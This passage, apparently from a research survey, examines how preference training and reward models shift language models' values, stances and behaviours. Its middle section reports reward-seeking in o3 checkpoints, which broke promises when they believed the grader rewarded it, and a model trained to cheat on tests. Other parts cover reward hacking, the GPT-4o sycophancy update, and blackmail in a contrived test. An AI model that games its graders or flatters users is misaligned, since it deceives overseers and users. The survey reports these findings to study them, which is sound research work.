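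The PPO run was short, at about 890 steps (three passes through 9,453 prompts in batches of 32), and its learning rate was a twentieth of DPO's. A run that ends early can miss most of the effect. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment with the word "absolutely", the word stayed rare for 40 steps in one model and then took over. But the low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO used the same rate and still raised support for abortion by 43 points.

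PPO also learns only from answers that the policy generates. At least 86% of the WildChat model's answers on abortion were neutral, so PPO seldom had an opinionated answer to reward. DPO and SimPO train on the prepared pairs, whether or not the policy would generate such answers.

Results for Llama 3 3B fine-tuned on Alpaca support this explanation. At least 17% of its answers already opposed abortion, and PPO raised that share by 35 points when opposition was the preferred stance. On immigration, PPO raised opposition by 37 points, compared with 26 for DPO. The paper reports exactly the same changes for Qwen3 4B, so one set is probably a mistake, but PPO evidently changed the stances of at least one of these models substantially.

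Little drift under PPO is therefore compatible with PPO amplifying the weight a reward model gives to stances. With ordinary preference data, that weight is small, so there is little to amplify. The synthetic data should have made it large, but it had little effect because the PPO run was short and started from a mostly neutral policy.

### Kindness and candour

Preference pairs usually differ more in tone than in political stance, so training on them might move other values further than political ones. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance candour against kindness when someone asks for an opinion on a cake or a poem. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight remarks, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as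 "not amazing".

The researchers fitted these choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

P(remark | true opinion) ∝ exp( α × ( ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre ) )

U_inf measures how well a listener could infer the true opinion from the remark. U_soc is higher when the remark leads the listener to infer a more favourable opinion. U_pre measures self-presentation, or how well the remark conveys the balance of candour and kindness that the speaker wants to project. φ is that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. α measures how consistently the model picks the remark with the highest total.

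The three ω weights describe the policy's choices, so they measure expressed values and not the value weights in a reward model.

Murthy and colleagues tested all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and hh-rlhf) and two algorithms (PPO and DPO). They trained each model with one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, then one pass of preference training. For PPO, they scored answers with ArmoRM, a public reward model.

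The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and training on hh-rlhf generally led to a higher weight on kindness. But differences between the starting models persisted. Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama did, whichever dataset and algorithm Murthy and colleagues used. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so these differences may not come from pretraining. Christian and colleagues found a similar persistence in reward models.

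PPO and DPO mostly produced similar patterns. The exception was φ, which ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs but almost reached 1 for Qwen under DPO. The PPO runs may have converged because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. The choice of dataset could affect them only through SFT and the prompts, and ArmoRM had already trained on parts of both datasets. The PPO results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a reward model trained on just one of the datasets.

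Even a φ of 0.7 means more weight on information than people gave it in the original psychology experiment, where φ was 0.49 when they were told to be informative and 0.37 when they were told to be kind. The comparison is approximate because that experiment used a slightly different rating scale.

### Uneven mixtures of opinion

Real training data may contain both sides of a disagreement in unequal amounts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the proportions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the remaining examples had the second group's answer.

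The researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both. All stages before the last used an even mixture, so each model entered the last stage with little preference for either group.

None of these paths used a learned reward model. For each prompt, GRPO drew one group's answer with probabilities that matched the mixture and used it as the target. It then rewarded any of the policy's eight sampled answers that chose the same option. The KL penalty was zero.

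The researchers counted how often a model's most probable answer matched each group's. Amplification is the first group's share of these matches minus its share of the training data. If 70% of the examples have the Democratic answer and the trained model gives it 90% of the time, amplification is 20 points. Average amplification over the uneven mixtures that contain both answers can be at most 25 points. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups.

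| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The models amplified the imbalance in the training data only on reworded versions of training questions. On new questions, they leaned towards the majority in the data, but less strongly than the data did. When the researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, most of the amplification on the reworded questions disappeared.

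Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. A model that perfectly learned a 70–30 mixture would give the majority's answer a probability of 70%, but it would score as if it agreed with the majority every time, because that answer would always be the most probable. When Liu, Xu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell for every path, most for SFT, but didn't disappear. The original measure still matters to users because many applications return the most probable answer or something close to it.

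Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last, which is surprising because a completed GRPO run with no KL penalty should amplify the imbalance fully. The researchers suggest that GRPO had little training signal, because all eight samples often gave the same option and so earned nearly equal rewards.

Their measurements of confidence support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT on an even mixture, and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. For a question with two options, this means favouring one option about 79% and 95% of the time, respectively. All eight samples in a group would then agree about 15% of the time after SFT and 66% after DPO. The path with DPO before GRPO probably amplified least because GRPO hardly moved the policy from its balanced starting point.

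A second experiment also fits that interpretation. The researchers used SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B eleven different degrees of preference for Democratic or Republican answers, then tried to bring each version back to balance. A second round of SFT on a nearly even mixture of examples balanced every version. DPO on an even mixture changed the preference little, so balancing a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of opposing examples.

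Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, no mixture in that stage could restore balance for 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 versions of Qwen3 and 8 of OLMo 2. With DPO last, the figures were 3, 7 and 0. The models on these paths had received the original, uneven mixture in both of the first two stages, so their preferences may have been more firmly established. GRPO's failure to move a confident policy could still explain both the weak amplification in one experiment and the persistent preferences in the other.

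You can't tell from a model's answers whether it has favoured them since early in training or switched to them later. In one test, researchers trained models in two stages, then undid half of the change that the second stage had made to the network. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers reverted on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 1% for models that had favoured Democratic answers since the first stage.

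### SFT in Gemini

SFT also seems to matter most in a much larger system. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only SFT after pretraining with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on 50,000 real user prompts and in tests of moral dilemmas, responses to harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task.

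The team had expected otherwise, and they warn that the result may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini. The finding also rests on comparing two finished models. Reinforcement learning might have changed these behaviours a great deal if SFT had not already settled them.

SFT data can carry the effects of earlier training. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tested, the small models' opinions leaned towards those of the model that had supplied the answers, although the training text contained no opinion questions. If a developer's SFT data include an earlier model's answers, values that model acquired through reinforcement learning could pass to the next one.

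That could make unwanted traits hard to remove. In a follow-up on Gemini, Google DeepMind found that filtering out SFT examples with undesirable behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. It examined traits including negative emotion, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test.

### Values or the grader's approval

All these measurements concern what a model's answers express, so they can't distinguish a policy that has learned to be honest from one that has learned that honesty earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a program that checks code.

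*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game scored highly by spinning in circles. It wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. Reward-seeking can also occur without reward hacking, as when a model could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice.

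A model that is simply told what its grader wants may not believe it or may recognise the test, so Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

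They applied this to saved copies from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Saved copy | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the models had followed the leadership's wishes, the pattern would have been reversed. The honesty of the copy from late in training depended largely on whether it believed honesty earned reward. In the second condition, the rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so someone who measured only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

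To check whether later copies had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers ran similar tests on coding style, such as whether a model used single or double quotation marks. Some documents set the grader's preference against that of users or developers, while others set two other authorities against each other. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average over the run, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The results for the other authorities changed comparatively little, so better absorption is an unlikely explanation.

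The team also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Training that rewards one kind of cheating may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These results concern reinforcement learning broadly, and they don't establish that a reward model trained on human comparisons has the same effect. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find it. A negative result on one model can't overturn the findings on o3, but it's still unclear which features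 of a model or its training produce reward-seeking.

Variety in the training tasks may be one reason models learn to reason about what earns reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which a policy can either learn separate habits for each task or reason about what earns reward. More varied training makes it more likely that the policy learns the second strategy, because that strategy works on every task. With enough variety, this can happen even if the policy rarely reasons about reward at the start. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, and testing it on language models would require varying the tasks while holding the amount of training fixed.

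Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result predicts whether an attribute will have grown at the exact solution. Measuring these pressures during training could also help explain why a trait such as reward-seeking spreads in one run but not in another.

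## How combining and retraining reward signals changes the weights

Developers usually train a policy on several reward signals, or on a reward that changes over time. OpenAI rewards ChatGPT's answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the relative weighting of these signals shapes the finished model's behaviour. Developers also change the reward when they add or remove signals between versions, or retrain reward models on new comparisons. The balance between signals can also shift during a training run, even if the weights assigned to them stay fixed.

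### Effective weights in a sum of rewards

The usual way to combine rewards is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add them up. But the policy learns from differences in reward among its answers to the same prompt, so a signal that scores all of those answers equally has no effect, however large its weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much each signal counts under GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of sampled answers. If the signals are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between signal k and the total that drives training is

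wₖσₖ / √( w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … )

where wₖ is the signal's weight and σₖ its standard deviation among the sampled answers. The product wₖσₖ is in effect the signal's real weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and user approval a weight of 0.2, and that the policy gradually learns to be accurate.

| Stage | Spread of accuracy | Spread of approval | Accuracy's correlation with the total | Approval's correlation with the total |
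|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Most answers accurate | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Nearly all accurate | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

By the last stage, approval drives almost all of the training, although the weights are still 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval. Losing a point of accuracy still lowers the reward as much as losing four points of approval. If the policy began to sacrifice accuracy, wrong answers would reappear among the samples and accuracy would regain its influence. Effective weights therefore describe each signal's current influence on training, and a completed run could still end where the nominal weights imply. But real runs often stop early, and an error too rare to appear in a group of eight answers isn't penalized.

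Differences in scale have the same effect from the start. Two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give the same correlations as the last row of the table. In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words, and scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy rose to 0.66. GPT-4o mini, judging both aspects together, chose these translations over the original model's 68.8% of the time, while it chose ordinary GRPO's over the original's 35.6% of the time. With two other starting models,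 ordinary GRPO also lowered accuracy but still beat the original.

Changing the nominal weights on rewards may have little effect on a model's behavior. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, GRPO cut the share of overlong answers on a competition test from 85.6% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a point. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

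The researchers attribute this to the model maximising the easier reward first, whatever its weight. GRPO's arithmetic probably contributes. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers removes the incentive to keep wrong answers short. With this change, GRPO had an accuracy of 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were overlong. Lowering the weight on length then steadily weakened the model's adherence to the limit, as one would expect.

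Giving one part of the reward more weight can lower the score for that part. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. The syntax score was 0.926 with unweighted rewards, but fell to 0.662 when syntax made up 60% of the reward. With the larger Qwen2.5 14B, every uneven weighting improved pragmatic quality and worsened syntax, whichever one it was meant to emphasise.

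### When one signal saturates

He, Bi and colleagues (*SAW*, 2026) recorded a shift like the one in the table when they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to call software tools, with equal weights on correctness and format. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format reward had barely begun to rise from near zero. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness probably had more influence at first simply because its range was wider.

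Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation fixes the scale but can amplify noise. If a nearly saturated reward differs by 0.05 between answers for no good reason, the division makes that difference count as much as a real difference in another reward. If the answers score exactly the same, the reward provides no signal. *JudgePanel* (2026) addresses this second case by raising the weights of rewards that are below target and lowering those of rewards that have reached it. He et al. instead weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean. This raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Their data clearly show saturation, but these gains are too small to show that it does much harm in short runs.

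*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward model that scores answers along several internal dimensions, and a controller that rebalances them when one starts to dominate the variation in reward. The controller made almost no difference in the first epoch. The policy kept improving with the controller on, but without it, the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark fell between the second and fifth epochs, by 9.35 points with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and by 8.10 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

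### Where each component stops helping

Raising a reward may no longer improve the answers, even if the reward still varies. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the points where improvement stops in a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

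When the researchers optimised either component alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell, as it does when a single reward model is over-optimised. They use "proxy point" for the component's value when the score starts to fall. The best pair of values for the two components differed from the proxy points found separately. When components tend to rise together, optimising one also changes the other, so the limit for each depends on the other.

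Fixed weights can't keep two components at their separate limits, so the researchers let the weights change during training. In their best method, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each component reaches its proxy point. A component's weight rises while the component is below its proxy point and falls once the component is above it, and the weight can become negative. The resulting policy scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results.

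This small experiment used an old model, one dataset and two rewards, and finding the proxy points required repeated access to the evaluation score. It also exposes a weakness in weighting rewards by how much they vary. The rule from He and colleagues would give more weight to a component that still varied beyond its proxy point, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues would reduce its weight there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

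On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

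The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

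Changes to a reward signal can pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores sycophantic answers 0.3 lower than candid ones on average, and each of two changes adds 0.2 to the sycophantic answers' score. Sycophantic answers would still average 0.1 lower than candid ones with either change alone, but 0.1 higher with both. These figures are invented, because OpenAI published none.

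OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in trials seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of evidence the new reward used, so the trials were unlikely to reveal the reward's bias. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

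OpenAI's account doesn't fully establish the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish the signals' weights, measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or a training run with only one of the changes removed. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't disclosed the benchmarks it used to approve releases. The brief also states that OpenAI put heavier weights on user satisfaction. OpenAI itself described only an added signal and a primary signal with less influence. Adding a signal could reduce the primary signal's influence without anyone lowering its nominal weight.

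### A user-feedback reward with published weights

In a similar experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. About one reply in a thousand received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the reward weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and changing only the weight on predicted hearts.

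| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their messages became more cheerful but barely changed in length.

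Safety scores fell too. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals. The team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

The gain at the lower weight is uncertain because hearts are so rare. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. The team used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so no answer was scored on the weighted sum. Helpfulness could still fall because one network had to learn from all three rewards. The experiment didn't measure agreement with false beliefs, so it can't confirm OpenAI's diagnosis. But it shows that a user-feedback reward can lower helpfulness at a tenth of the nominal weight, even when the other weights stay the same.

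### Goblins

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting it was designed for, and after developers have removed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Use of these words grew in later models and was most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. That style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses did.

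The Nerdy style had its own reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The instructions for the style asked for playful language and didn't mention creatures. The preference resembles the bonus for "absolutely" that Bhaskar and colleagues planted, except that it was unintended.

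OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions, which the same network produces.

The habit also spread through fine-tuning on models' own answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on these examples may in turn produce similar ones for training the next model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

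The account doesn't give the size of the reward's bonus or how much of the spread came from each route. Separating the routes' effects would take a training run with the reward but without the reused answers. The goblin mentions were a harmless quirk, and they were traceable because a word is easy to count. A tendency to agree too readily could spread by the same routes, but it would be harder to trace because no single word identifies it.

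### Why a reward model loses accuracy

Even a single, unchanged reward model can become less accurate as the policy improves, because its training comparisons usually come from an early policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that most of that policy's answers earn low rewards, so the reward model has learned little about distinguishing between excellent ones.

The arithmetic of effective weights also applies here if we treat the reward model's error as another signal in the sum. Suppose that, among the early policy's answers, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both follow bell curves. The reward model then picks the better of two answers 85% of the time. If training makes the answers more alike, reducing the standard deviation of true quality to 0.3, accuracy falls to 67% even if the errors stay the same size. New kinds of answer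 may also make the errors larger.

How fast this happens depends on the task. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a language-model judge against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy gave during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy hadn't learned to inflate its score. But 100 steps is a short run, and questions with an answer key give a judge less room for error than questions of tone or tact.

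### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The standard remedy is to repeat the loop of comparison, retraining and optimisation that Ouyang and colleagues described. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and called it iterated online RLHF. They gave crowd-workers several versions of the policy at once to keep the answers varied. Crowd-workers preferred the resulting models to those from a single round. But the researchers acknowledged that the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh answers.

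In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the process under more controlled conditions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, labelling answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters on those labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

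In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive scores at similar distances. This held even when the reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the gain came partly from which answers the comparisons covered. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

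Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as one round's data, which explains some of its advantage. A sample from all rounds that was the same size as one round's data did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Keeping old comparisons may also preserve weights that the reward model can't learn from new ones, such as a penalty for rudeness that the policy no longer shows.

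The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model every time was the most reliable, although it discards what the policy has learned. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because its answers had become too uniform for further training to do much. Starting from a point between a round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most didn't recover.

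These models are tiny by current standards, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would probably gain less from each new batch. Wolf and colleagues also tracked a single gold score, so their results don't show which values gained or lost weight between rounds. Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it trained leaves it unchanged, but a small change in the reward can lead PPO to a very different policy.

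Meta has used repeated retraining on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with reward models retrained on recent conversations. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The team found users' reactions noisy and kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward. It eventually used only two predicted reactions, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, to select examples for fine-tuning. It also removed comparisons in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emoji. The trials measured engagement, which was also the goal of training, so they can't show whether the models became more or less candid.

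Some recent methods update the reward model continuously. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), each batch of the policy's answers trains both the reward model and the policy, without waiting for new human comparisons. This keeps the reward model's training up to date with the policy's current answers. But it adds no new evidence about what people prefer, so any error in how the original comparisons weighted a value could persist or grow.

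## Methods that limit the divergence, and what they cost

Developers can correct a reward model between training rounds by collecting new human comparisons, but this is slow and expensive. Most other methods use only the comparisons a developer already has.

### Holding the policy back

The standard limit is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked like early stopping, and Aouad and colleagues tie the right amount of movement to the number of comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a set-up like Gao and colleagues' but reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a penalty coefficient of 0.2 (η = 5), which also removed much of the improvement.

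Weak penalties are risky because errors in the reward have an exponential effect on answer probabilities in the exact solution. At η = 10, if the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored answer rises by a factor of about 22,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the gold reward that a policy loses by optimising a proxy, and describes this loss as growing exponentially. However, the loss can't exceed the gap between the best and worst answers, so its growth must eventually level off.

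The same paper found that PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward than the exact solution at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close to it. A KL limit therefore reduces a trained policy's reward more than the theory implies, because some of the policy's divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward.

KL divergence also counts a change of wording as movement even when the meaning stays the same. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure movement in a space that should represent only what raters care about. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, which forces it to compress each answer into a noisy code before scoring it. Training maximises

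information about the raters' choice − c × other information about the text

where c sets the strength of the compression. The code should then lose details that don't help predict the choices. During policy training, the researchers subtract a penalty for an answer's distance from the SFT model's answers in this space. They measure each direction in units of its usual spread, so an answer counts as far away if it differs in ways that SFT answers rarely do.

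In tests on Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy trained with this latent penalty won 57.0% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.0% against a policy trained with a KL penalty on the same reward model. On harmlessness prompts, it won only 30.0% and lost 24.2%. The bottleneck learns what is relevant from the same comparisons as any other reward model, so it can't filter out length or flattery if these helped predict the raters' choices.

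Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of each update to the network. They first train briefly on clean examples and find the directions in which the parameters changed most. They then project every later gradient onto those directions. In this preliminary study, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with an exploitable shortcut. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was exploiting the shortcut within about 50 steps. After two passes through the data, its true reward was zero, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 with the projection.

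But the ordinary run reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so stopping it at the right moment would have achieved almost as much as the method did. The method also needs clean examples. In mathematics these are correct solutions, but for tone or candour somebody would have to decide what counts as clean, and that choice could influence the rest of training. Deng and colleagues didn't test the method with a reward model trained on preferences.

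### Combining several reward models

When reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores can limit the effect of any one model's errors. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and tried three rules for combining their scores. Hypothetical scores for three answers show how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
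|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, one model fooled | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, all models fooled | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the mean of the five reward models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrated above the sound one, while the two cautious rules don't. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 (η = 100) was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed.

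In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on unseen data. But on summarization and helpfulness prompts, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

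Ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds worked best. In one best-of-n test, the summaries selected by such an ensemble beat the SFT model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The reward models in the ensemble still shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries are less likely to contain errors.

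Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the members' average reward would produce. Averaging cancels independent errors but does not reduce a bias that all members share. Reward models built on the same base language model probably share a lot of bias, and pretraining several base models to avoid this would be very expensive.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't set a zero point for scores, which also makes it hard to combine scores from different reward models. If one model scores everything 10 points lower than the others, taking the lowest score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

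Scoring every answer with five reward models takes about five times the computation of scoring with one. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on parameter averaging has used only models with the same pretraining, so it misses the variety in pretraining that helped most in their tests. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, InfoRM beat WARM 61.1% of the time and beat an ensemble that averaged scores 49.2% of the time. This suggests that averaging parameters worked less well than averaging scores, although InfoRM's own developers ran the comparison.

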